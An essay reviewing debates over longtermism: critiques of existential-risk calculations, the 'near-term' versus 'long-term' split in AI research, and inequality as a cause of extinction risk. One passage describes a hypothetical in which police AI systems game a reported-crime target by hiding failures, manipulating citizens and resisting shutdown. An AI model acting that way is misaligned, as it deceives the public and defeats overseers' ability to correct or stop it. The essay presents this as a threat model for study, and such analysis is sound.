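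Thorstad also tries assumptions more favorable to longtermism. If the value of each century grows linearly, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If someone could cut the risk by 10% in every century, the gain at 20% would still be only five-ninths of one century's value. In all these variants, a high risk makes reducing it less valuable. People who stress how likely extinction is may therefore weaken their own case for treating it as overwhelmingly important.

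Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, this would buy a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. But people saved from a pandemic might still die out in some other way. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% a century and counts only the reduction in risk this century, the price rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. On the other two models, it is at least $35,000.

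The number of future people also depends on birth rates. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe. One 100-millionth of 30 billion is 300. Nobody can forecast birth rates with confidence over centuries, and Thorstad allows that these projections could be wrong. He also notes that, strangely, someone who accepts the total view might then find it more important to persuade people to have children than to prevent catastrophes.

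### If the danger passes

The simple model treats risk as constant. Ord and many others think the present period is exceptional and risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through it. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and agrees that it could restore the astronomical figures.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of reaching safety by fr(1−r)^(N−1). With f at 10%, r at 20% and a dangerous period of two centuries, that is 1.6 percentage points. If the later risk is 0.1% a century, the safe future is worth 999v, and 1.6% of it is about 16v, or 160 times what the cut is worth in the simple model. Thorstad's results for other cases, all with a risk of 20% during the dangerous period, show how quickly this gain disappears:

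| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the longtermist argument requires the period of danger to be short and followed by near-perfect safety. On the first point, Mogensen quotes Ord's answer that the present level of risk is "unsustainable" and so unlikely to last more than a few centuries. That is true, but extinction would also end the period, so the longtermist needs a reason to expect that risk will fall if humanity survives.

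Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser, becoming more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that even perfect unity would reduce the risk of extinction too little. Some countries contain more than a twentieth of the world's people, so a world government would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as those countries do. But the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord himself thinks natural dangers are a tiny part of the total risk, and an engineered plague could travel on a spaceship.

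Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. However, Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology, and he assumes that societies spend optimally. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a machine that can deflect an asteroid from the Earth can also be used to send one towards it.

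He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every risk. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) does dispute a leading argument for expecting AI to cause an existential catastrophe. If he is right, reducing other dangers becomes more valuable, because they threaten a longer expected future.

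A better reply for longtermists is that they needn't be sure. Someone who gives one chance in ten to the most favourable case in the table and nine in ten to the simple model should value the 10% cut at about 16v. One in ten is not a tiny probability, and Thorstad's doubts don't show that it should be much lower. But the favourable case requires risk to fall by a factor of 2,000 within two centuries, and someone who gave it one chance in 10,000 would value the cut at only 0.116v. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the probability given to the favourable case, and nobody has much evidence for what that probability should be.

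### Whether present suffering becomes negligible

Some critics object to the sum even if its figures are right. Émile Torres argued that longtermism can make every present problem short of extinction look trivial. Peter Singer, who has argued since the 1970s that the rich should give far more to the poor, agreed in a 2021 column on Common Dreams that longtermism can shrink present problems "to almost nothing". He also warned that it could excuse almost anything that improved humanity's odds of survival, and pointed out that Lenin and Stalin had appealed to the goal of communism to justify crimes Marx never intended. Singer did not suggest that any living longtermist would condone atrocities.

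The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of a book by MacAskill, makes a similar charge about the suffering of people alive today. It quotes the philosopher Alice Crary, who described effective altruism as "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". Effective altruism is the movement that tries to find out how money and time can do the most good. Crary's complaint applies as much to its work on bed nets as to its work on extinction, because she thinks looking for the most measurable benefit per dollar draws attention away from the causes of poverty.

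A longtermist can answer the first charge by pointing out that the sum does not reduce the value of saving the child with malaria. An epidemic that kills a million people is far worse than a flood that kills ten, but saying so does not belittle the ten. This is a fair answer to an accusation of callousness, but it does little for the child if a donor reads the sum and gives the money to something else. Whether many donors have done so is an empirical question that later became central to the dispute over AI.

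Singer proposes reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people now. He thinks helping people out of poverty and into school is about as likely as almost anything else to improve the course of history, and that it does good even if this century turns out not to be decisive.

This works only while the two aims don't conflict. Suppose one programme lowers the risk by two in 100 million and does nothing else, while another lowers it by one in 100 million and also saves a million people from dying of poverty. Singer's rule favours the second. On Bostrom's figures, the first is worth 200 million expected lives and the second 101 million. Singer can prefer the second only if he doubts the figures or denies that they settle the matter.

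The definition of strong longtermism does not excuse atrocities, because it ranks results and leaves open what people may do to bring them about. A longtermist can hold that nobody may kill an innocent person to make humanity slightly safer. But if enough expected lives can override a right, as many philosophers believe, then figures this large could override any right. Thorstad's corrections remove much of this threat to rights. They also make it easier for someone who simply wants to do the most good to justify continuing to help the present poor.

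Crary's objection is harder to answer with numbers because a sum of wellbeing leaves out injustice, as in the case of Ada and Ben. An effective altruist can say they should fund changing an institution if that would do the most good, but the institution would then matter only for how much it reduces wellbeing.

### Small chances and strong claims

Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) argues against an assumption both sides have so far shared, that benefits to different people can be added up. It builds on the view, held by many philosophers, that you should save one person's life rather than cure the headaches of any number of others. On this view, you should compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding the small ones together.

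The strength of a claim also depends on probability, so a person who will certainly die without your help has a stronger claim than one who faces a slight risk. In Bostrom's example, each future person gains a one in 100 million chance of having a life. Each therefore has a very weak claim, and on this view 10^16 such claims do not outweigh one strong claim from somebody alive. Curran argues that future people's claims are typically weak for this reason, whether we look at each person's prospects beforehand or at how things might turn out. If those people would otherwise never exist, it is doubtful that they have a claim at all.

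The obvious reply is that charities for the poor mostly provide small chances too. If a bed net costs $5 and it takes $5,000 to save a life, then about one net in a thousand saves somebody. Each child who sleeps under one has a claim to a one-in-a-thousand chance of rescue. That claim is 100,000 times stronger than the future person's, but much weaker than that of someone facing certain death. A strict version of the view would therefore have us spend $5,000 to save one person from the certain loss of a foot before we bought nets for a thousand children. Most people would protect the children, one of whom will probably die without the nets.

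Curran's side can reply that among a thousand children, one will probably live because of the nets, even if nobody can say which. But extinction would affect everyone, so reducing its probability by one in 100 million will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. This seems to me the right place to draw the line, if there is one, because the objection would then apply to Bostrom's calculation but not to bed nets and vaccines.

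It still allows some arguments for putting extinction prevention ahead of helping the poor. If Ord's one-in-six estimate is roughly right, and some programme could lower the risk by one percentage point, each person now alive would gain an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of escaping catastrophe. That is ten times the chance the net gives the child, and the argument does not rely on the claims of people who may never exist.

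Thorstad thinks critics have a harder position to defend if they accept the longtermists' figures and object only on principle. They are then refusing to save lives at 14 cents each because the chances are small, which is much more uncomfortable than refusing would be if the true price were thousands of dollars.

### Number or kind

The calculation measures a child with malaria and a person in the year 1,000,000 in the same unit, and ranks the ways of helping them by how many units a dollar buys. The ranking therefore depends on the figures used. On Bostrom's assumptions, a $1 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million saves a life for $10, far less than bed nets cost per life saved. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20% a century, the same programme saves a life for $20 million, which is 4,000 times the cost with bed nets. If poverty and extinction were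 different kinds of concern, a new forecast of risk or birth rates could not reverse their order like this, so the calculation shows at most a difference in number.

Present inequality and human extinction differ in kind only on the view that morality is about people's claims on one another. That view separates people who will live at some time from people who never will, rather than present people from future ones. Somebody born at the bottom of a caste order in 2400 will have a claim on the people around her, whatever the non-identity problem implies about her claims on us. She therefore belongs in the same group as today's poor.

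## 2018 to 2022: "near-term" and "long-term" problems in AI research

AI researchers disagreed about which problems deserved their attention. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times that worry about an existential threat from AI was a distraction. She thought sexism and racism in existing software might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. Bostrom and others feared that machines much more intelligent than people could end humanity, and wanted to start preparing early.

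### Presentists and futurists

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, named the two sides presentists and futurists in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Presentists say that attention should go to AI that exists or soon will, while futurists say it should go to AI that might one day transform the world. Baum admitted that he was generalising, since some people held both views.

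He traces the futurists back to early AI researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that machines might improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrower systems, and some worried that talk of thinking machines would damage their reputations. The argument revived in the 2010s. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, made distant projections look more plausible, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led people to take them seriously.

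The two camps did not match the two concerns closely. Some futurists just wanted to build a thinking machine. Many presentists were engineers who thought narrow systems made better science and left the effects on society to others. Baum suggested instead dividing people who develop AI for its own sake from people who want it to benefit society, which would make Crawford and Bostrom allies.

Baum also thought that the two sides shared the moral principle that everyone matters equally, which is why people oppose racial bias. But if future people matter equally too, and there could be many more of them, today's bias may seem minor. Crawford had written about software for assessing criminals in the United States that led to harsher sentences for black people than for white people. Baum found it ironic that a belief in equality could lead someone to ignore such bias.

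The irony depends on two meanings of equality. These futurists count everyone's wellbeing equally when they add it up. A black defendant who gets a longer sentence than a white defendant with the same record objects that the court treated them unequally. As with Ada and Ben, adding up wellbeing does not address that objection.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two "seemingly separate" communities of researchers. One worked on immediate or imminent problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on less certain ones, such as machines with broad superhuman abilities. People now often call these communities AI ethics and AI safety. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought it was a mistake to see their problems as unconnected. Policies and research directions chosen now could affect the distant future, so people who care about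 that future have reason to follow present disputes. People working on present problems could also use the other community's forecasts.

### Four dimensions in one distinction

The terms themselves were causing some of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used them to mean several things at once. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues as those society was already grappling with, which is a matter of time. It defined long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced, which is a matter of technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions:

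- Capabilities: how advanced the systems are. Employers already use software to sort job applications, but in 2020 nobody had a machine that could do all the intellectual work a person can.
- Impacts: how far off the effects are. A self-driving car that crashes hurts people at once, while a change in what people regard as private may take decades to affect how they live.
- Certainty: how well anyone understands the problem. Researchers can measure whether software rejects more women than men. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because people had never set foot there.
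- Extremity: how bad the effects could be. A biased job advertisement may cost someone an interview, while a false alarm in a system that detects nuclear attacks could start a war.

All four are matters of degree and can vary independently. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) gives the example of the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, which the United States planned to keep flying through the 2050s. If the air force installed 2020 targeting software in one, technology that was already ordinary could still be helping to aim bombs thirty years later. This is plausible, since some American nuclear weapon systems still used floppy disks from the 1970s in 2016.

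The more extreme a possible harm from AI is, the more speculative it tends to be. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this explains much of the divide between the two communities. They thought the divide had led researchers to neglect the lasting effects of fairly ordinary systems, and they focused most of their own work on those effects.

The division also left out the years in between. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time people can see them, it is often too late to change them. Baum hoped both camps would care about this middle period, but he admitted that presentists might find it too obscure and futurists might find it too unimportant.

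### An argument about dates

Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the confusion with a dispute from 2016. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni claimed in an article that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He had asked them when it would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book". Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and he was still worried. Etzioni had not asked whether AI was dangerous, but Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that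 human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important the danger was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive doesn't settle either question. Someone who expects it in 2080 may want to start now because the safety research could take sixty years, while someone who expects it in 2030 may see nothing useful to do.

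Expected dates for very capable AI have moved closer since these papers appeared. Baum (2016) described people who wanted action against machines that might be decades or centuries away, but some forecasters now expect very capable AI within this decade. Etzioni's 25 years run from 2016 to 2041, so anyone who expects superintelligence before then can't use his argument for ignoring it.

### A welfare office and a police force

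Suppose a welfare office buys software to find people who claim too much. Managers judge it by how much money it saves, so they don't notice that it flags irregular wages as fraud. It cuts off thousands of poor families who have done nothing wrong. Auditors eventually count these families and the office repays the money, but the fraud warnings stay in their records, where officials still see them when the children apply for housing or jobs as adults.

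*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) illustrates loss of control with a police force that gradually hands its decisions to AI systems trained to reduce reported crime. At first the figures improve, and the government trains fewer officers, until it can no longer take the work back. Because the systems are trained to reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, as they become more capable they lower the figures by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Reported crime would rise if people took back control, so the systems oppose any attempt to shut them down. Suppose that experts expect AI capable of this within ten years, and that it might kill people who got in its way.

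| | Welfare software | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing technology | Well beyond existing technology |
| Impacts | At once, and for as long as the records follow the families | In about ten years, and perhaps permanently |
| Certainty | Auditors have counted the wrongful cuts, but nobody knows how the records will affect grandchildren | Experts disagree about whether it would happen at all |
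| Extremity | Ruinous for thousands of families | Possibly the death of everyone |

Most researchers would have called the welfare software a near-term problem and loss of control a long-term one. But a girl who is five when her family loses its money would be only fifteen when people lost control of the police systems. If she and her child each became parents at thirty, her grandchild would be born 55 years after the office made its mistake, and might still be poorer because of it.

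A longtermist could reply that 55 years is not long. If each generation passed on half of its disadvantage, the tenth generation after the girl's would inherit about a thousandth of hers, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. This is a good reply if the harm comes from one office's mistake. Inequality would last much longer only if something kept renewing it. Clarke and Whittlestone, who count the far future as starting roughly a century from now, suggest how AI might do that. People who are already rich and powerful would keep getting its benefits, while poor people would lack access to them and face more of the harm. Whether existing systems could start such a cycle was still an open question in 2022.

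The two cases have a similar technical cause. The welfare office measured money saved instead of fraud prevented, and the police measured reported crime instead of actual crime. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that predictive policing software already has a smaller version of this fault. Learning how to give a machine the right target might therefore help with both problems.

But harms with a common cause can still differ. The office checked only people who claimed benefits, so only they risked a false accusation. They can complain that officials treated them as suspects because they were poor. If the police systems killed everyone, the rich would die too, and the main reason to prevent it would be to save people's lives, as with the asteroid.

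Two concerns can differ in all four dimensions without differing in kind, so none of the dimensions captures this difference. Prunkl and Whittlestone come closer to capturing it when they discuss the beliefs behind people's priorities. Some of these beliefs are factual, such as how fast AI will improve, and others are moral, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, or whether we should help the worst off first. They expect someone who puts the worst off first to work on social justice, however certain or extreme other problems are.

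That is probably true of most people who hold this view, but the view does not require it. Early death is one of the worst things that can happen to anyone, and an extinction would kill the poor along with everyone else, so someone could work on preventing loss of control for the sake of the poor.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, thought the two communities could cooperate without settling any of this. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. Such agreements are meant for cases where people urgently need to act but are unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon. Stix and Maas credit them with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

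Stix and Maas give the example of a law restricting the tools that companies and governments use to shape what people see and believe. Someone concerned with present harm could support it because companies already use personal data to influence their customers. Someone concerned with the distant future could support the same law because one generation might use such tools to impose its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas expected similar agreement on military AI, disinformation, and how researchers should handle work that others could misuse.

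They also argue that experts lose influence when they quarrel. Nanotechnology researchers argued bitterly in public in 2003 and, on this account, missed a chance to promote responsible development of their field. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policies and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. A few cases like these don't prove much, and the missile scientists may have cooperated well because they already wanted much the same thing.

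Stix and Maas admit that such an agreement has several limits. Because the parties never work out where their agreement ends, it may break down when AI changes. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Proposing it also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute. They especially warn against agreeing on vague phrases. Anyone can accept that developers should be responsible, but supporting a certification scheme with named safety tests is a specific commitment.

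Money is another difficulty. Suppose both communities campaign for an AI inspectorate and get one, but it can afford to inspect either 200 welfare offices or one company's most advanced model. The inspectors then have to decide which matters more, so they have to weigh the reasons for concern that everyone had set aside. People whose concerns differ in kind can still agree on a policy, so a shared campaign does not show that their concerns are of the same kind.

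*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) appeared after open letters about the dangers of AI had made the quarrel much more public. It called the chance of such a truce "perhaps slim" and suggested putting all AI risks on one chart, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Bias would be extremely likely but less severe, and runaway AI unlikely but as severe as possible. Sætra and Danaher expected some critics to refuse, because those critics see the choice of which risks to discuss as political. Like Bostrom's ranking of risks, the chart leaves out whether one group is harming another.

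## 2021 to 2026: inequality as a cause of extinction risk

A chart that plots each danger as a separate point also doesn't show that one danger can make another more likely. Ord called a condition that does this a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) follows his definition, under which a risk factor may not threaten humanity's future by itself but raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might kill millions without ending humanity but would give the countries fighting it reasons to build and use more dangerous weapons.

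If inequality is a risk factor, then someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to reduce it.

### Near, middle and far future

Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argued that inequality is probably a cause of extinction risk, and knew of no earlier philosophical work connecting the two. They asked whether a rich country would do good by making its incomes somewhat more equal, and whether the answer changes over longer periods. They measured good by total wellbeing and considered only incomes after taxes and benefits within a single country. They did not say how a government should reduce inequality, or whether doing so would protect the future better than other policies.

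To separate near effects from distant ones, they varied the rate of pure time preference. They were not recommending any of the rates. A high rate simply hides everything except the near future. One unit of wellbeing counts for roughly this much at each rate:

| Years from now | 5% a year | 0.2% a year | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.82 | 1 |
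| 500 | almost 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1 |

At a 5% discount rate, wellbeing 10 years from now counts about 40% less than wellbeing today, and wellbeing 50 years from now counts about a twelfth as much. At a zero rate, wellbeing counts the same whenever it occurs. In the journal version, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) replaced the discount rates with three periods, the next 50 years, the next 500 to 1,000 years, and the whole future. They say the choice of method does not affect the argument.

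The short-term case for reducing inequality relies on the fact that money does more for people who have less of it. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that when one household has twice the income of another, its life satisfaction is about 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale, whether the incomes are $10,000 and $20,000 or $80,000 and $160,000. If transfers have the same effect, moving $10,000 a year from a household on $80,000 to one on $10,000 would raise the poorer household's satisfaction by about 0.3 points and lower the richer one's by about 0.06. The true gain might be smaller, since households with different incomes also differ in health and schooling. But people in unequal rich countries also report less satisfaction at a given income, perhaps because they think the gap is unfair.

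Inequality tends to persist over centuries because rich people gain political power and use it to stay rich, but growth could matter more. The economist Tyler Cowen points out that if the American economy had grown by one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. So if equality slows growth, it could eventually do great harm. Suppose each doubling of GDP adds only 0.1 points of wellbeing. After 500 years, an economy growing at 4% would have doubled about seven more times than one growing at 3%, and its people would be about 0.7 points better off.

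The evidence on whether equality slows growth is mixed. Between 1994 and 2014, about as many studies found that inequality goes with faster growth as with slower growth. Schmidt and Juijn give most weight to Federico Cingano's study of rich countries, in which lowering the Gini coefficient by one point, on a scale of 100, goes with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. Cingano found that the gap that mattered was between the poorest 40% and everyone else, and did not find that growth suffers when the very rich get richer. Inequality may also slow growth by weakening institutions, for instance when rich people capture a government or when citizens stop trusting one another enough to pay for schools. Schmidt and Juijn conclude that equality is more likely to help growth than to hurt it.

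None of this concerns extinction. But if all times count equally, even a slight effect on humanity's chance of survival could matter more than all of it. The evidence for such an effect is much thinner, and Schmidt and Juijn point out that testing human extinction empirically would be unethical. They therefore use weak evidence too, and let each piece change their estimate a little.

### From a wider income gap to a catastrophe

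Inequality may raise extinction risk by worsening climate change. In recent decades, rich countries with more unequal incomes have tended to emit more carbon than equally rich but more equal countries. This may be because people in unequal countries work longer hours and buy more to keep up with each other, and because wealthy industries block regulation. But earlier studies found the opposite relation or none, and in poorer countries greater equality still goes with higher emissions, since people who escape poverty start to buy things like cars. Climate change is probably not the largest existential risk, so it may matter mostly by making other dangers worse, for instance if droughts lead to wars over water.

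Robeyns (2025) argues in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future* that humanity cannot get much closer to ecologically sustainable human development unless it directly tackles economic inequality, including extreme wealth, rather than only reducing poverty. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Justice Report* similarly treats climate action and social justice as aims that support each other, and proposes to limit warming to about 1.8°C instead of more than 4°C (as reported by the United Nations, 2026). But people could fail to live sustainably for a very long time without dying out, so these arguments bear on extinction only if that failure would threaten everyone's survival.

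A second worry is that inequality may lead governments to do too little about existential risk. Reducing that risk often takes public goods that markets won't supply, such as preparation for a pandemic that may never come. According to Schmidt and Juijn, researchers increasingly agree that high inequality leads to elite capture, in which rich people bend laws and institutions to their own interests, though such power is hard to measure. Schmidt and Juijn expect a captured government to neglect distant dangers because oil companies, arms makers and shareholders mostly want results soon.

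However, an elite might care more about the distant future than voters do. Rich donors already fund a significant part of the work on existential risk, for instance through Open Philanthropy. Schmidt and Juijn reply that narrowing income gaps would still leave large fortunes, and that a donor can pay for research without controlling a government. This answers the objection to their own proposal, but a country that taxed away its largest fortunes might well lose some of this research. They also consider whether rich people are more patient, but point out that someone can wait for a good return on their own investment without caring about people thousands of years from now. A country that gave an enlightened elite control and then regretted it might also have no way to take control back.

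Inequality also seems to reduce trust, and people who distrust each other may be less willing to follow quarantine rules or pay for shared protection. The most direct evidence comes from ordinary disasters. The economist Matthew Kahn found that, among countries with similar GDP, the more equal ones have fewer deaths from natural disasters. This may tell us something about larger catastrophes, but a country hit by an earthquake can get help from its neighbours, which might not be possible in an engineered pandemic.

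Adam Bonica and colleagues compared income inequality in the United States with polarisation in the House of Representatives and found a correlation of up to 0.95, depending on the period. A correlation of 1 would mean that one could be predicted perfectly from the other. But any two things that rise steadily over the same decades will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. Polarisation could also cause inequality, because a deadlocked Congress finds it harder to pass laws that redistribute income. Schmidt and Juijn acknowledge both problems and claim only that there is a real chance inequality is part of the cause of polarisation.

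Even if inequality causes polarisation, it raises extinction risk this way only if polarisation makes conflict more likely and the conflict involves weapons that could end humanity. There is some evidence that polarisation makes violence more likely both within and between countries. Arms races can also lead to catastrophe by accident, as the near misses of the Cold War showed. Each step is plausible, but the overall effect of inequality on extinction risk could still be weak.

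Finally, more equal societies may teach people to cooperate. They give more foreign aid and do better on an index of peacefulness, and their citizens might extend the same concern to future generations. New technologies might then be less dangerous, because people would have built the institutions to manage them. But rich, peaceful countries have many other things in common that could explain this pattern. Schmidt and Juijn also concede that this argument slightly changes the question, because the public commitment to equality that keeps gaps small may itself encourage cooperation. Narrowing the gaps without that commitment would then do less to help people cooperate.

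### Collapse in a model and in history

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, had already built a mathematical model in which inequality can destroy a society. It extends biologists' predator–prey models, in which wolves multiply while rabbits are plentiful, eat too many of them, and then starve until the rabbits recover. In HANDY, people are the predators and nature is the prey, but people can also store what they take, and they are divided into commoners, who produce wealth, and elites, who only consume it.

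Two of its four equations describe nature, y, and stored wealth, w:

change in y = γy(λ − y) − δcy

change in w = δcy − commoners' consumption − elites' consumption

Nature regrows at a speed that depends on γ, up to a limit of λ. There are c commoners, and δ measures how heavily each uses nature. Whatever they take goes into the store, which both classes live off. The other two equations track the numbers of commoners and elites. People in both classes die faster when they don't get enough to live on.

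Suppose each member of the elite consumes ten times as much as a commoner, and the store falls to half of what the society needs. Commoners now get half of what they need, and more of them die. The elites still get five times what they need and will not go hungry until the store falls below a tenth of the required level. By then there may be too few commoners left to produce food, and the society collapses even though nature is recovering. In the model, a society without elites can also collapse by exhausting nature. Motesharrei and colleagues conclude that either inequality or overuse can cause collapse on its own, and that a society can avoid collapse by distributing resources equitably and using nature no faster than it can sustain.

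*The HANDY model of human and nature dynamics* (2014), a critical review on the World Socialist Web Site, notes that the model is supposed to cover everything from simple egalitarian groups to contemporary capitalism. Yet its four equations leave out trade, inventions and government, and the commoners cannot revolt. The elites are a burden by assumption, so it isn't surprising that a heavy enough burden brings the society down. Motesharrei and colleagues say the results agree with the historical record, but a model with different causes might produce the same rise and fall. A summary on the P2P Foundation's page *HANDY Model for Civilisational Collapse Scenarios* calls the model a thought experiment, intended for long-term behaviour rather than short-term forecasts. It shows how inequality could destroy a society, but it does not show how often this has happened.

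Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many past states and empires, which he calls Goliaths, became fragile because of inequality. Elites competed for status and took more and more from everyone else, until the society could no longer withstand a shock such as a drought or an invasion. This is difficult to test because historians have few good measures of ancient inequality, and the same societies often had other problems, such as overstretched armies.

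Kemp also thinks that many ordinary people were better off after an empire fell, because nobody was left to tax or conscript them. If so, past collapses are poor evidence that inequality leads to extinction. After the western Roman Empire fell, most of its people's descendants carried on farming. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because the world is so interconnected and states have nuclear weapons. In his argument, the danger of extinction therefore comes from the inequality that weakened past societies combined with modern weapons, and history has no completed examples of that combination.

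### Concentrated power and AI

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a similar argument about AI, suggesting that systems already in use could raise existential risk by changing who has power over whom. Governments can use surveillance to control their citizens. States competing to build better AI may neglect safety and put less effort into reducing other dangers. Large companies can also resist governments, so they might be able to resist safety rules. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

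They also argue that recommendation algorithms polarise voters and spread false information, making it harder to respond to a pandemic or climate change. But they present all this as a hypothesis rather than a measurement. They chose not to weigh it against the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so we cannot tell from their account whether AI raises the risk on balance. Not all of it is about inequality either, since two equally powerful states can have an arms race.

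In September 2026 the economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, connected the AI race with extreme wealth. He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, but they may all end up worse off than if they had all held back. If one country restrains its companies, another may overtake it, so Basu wants the United States and China to reach an agreement. He considers it possible that AI systems will turn against their makers, but thinks it more realistic that a few extremely rich people will use AI to set up an authoritarian world state. He therefore proposes a special tax on their wealth, with the money going to people on low incomes.

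This argument is about dictatorship, not extinction. But a permanent dictatorship, the kind of lock-in that worries other writers on AI, would count as an existential catastrophe. The tax also wouldn't end the race by itself, because two companies owned by millions of small savers would face the same dilemma. If Cingano is right that growth does not slow when the very rich get richer, the case for taxing them has to rest on their power, as Basu's does.

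Basu also opposes charging ahead if no agreement is reached. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and suggests that a balance of power might encourage restraint with AI too. If he is right, inequality between states could be dangerous as well. But this is one case, and every additional nuclear power raises the chance of an accident.

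### When equality might raise the risk

Schmidt and Juijn also consider how equality could make extinction more likely. If equality speeds up growth, it may also speed up the development of dangerous technology and leave less time to make that technology safe. But a richer world can spend more on vaccines, and people have less reason to fight over shares of wealth when the total is growing. They think most longtermists are somewhat in favour of growth, but they don't regard the matter as settled. Growth is also a crude measure of danger, because an arms race could slow the economy by disrupting trade while speeding up the development of weapons.

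Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls in a different argument, about political equality. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* argues that existential risk gives a significant reason not to treat democracy as a requirement of justice. If people must choose the principles they would want earlier generations to have followed, as in Rawls's later account of saving, they will presumably want principles that kept humanity safe. Even if they thought only of their own generation, Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of catastrophe within a century would worry them.

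Porter and Gibbons then argue that democracies are badly suited to this problem. Many existential risks are remote, improbable and technically complicated. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to learn about these risks or to give up beliefs that their friends share. Politicians want visible benefits before the next election, and the people who would be harmed by their neglect cannot vote yet. So nobody can be confident that democracy always reduces existential risk better than any alternative would.

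Some defenders of democracy reply that large groups can be wise even if their members know little. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 49% chance. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters have even a 50% chance of being right on many important issues, and real voters influence one another. Existing democracies outperform existing dictatorships in many ways, but Porter and Gibbons reply that we should also compare democracies with liberal systems nobody has tried.

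Porter and Gibbons propose letting societies experiment, for example by choosing legislators by lot or giving more political power to people who know more. Citizens would keep their other basic liberties, and Rawls's difference principle would still apply, so the inequality in political power would have to benefit those who had less of it. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know of a better system than democracy, or that their reason outweighs every reason for democracy, such as the self-respect that people gain from having an equal vote.

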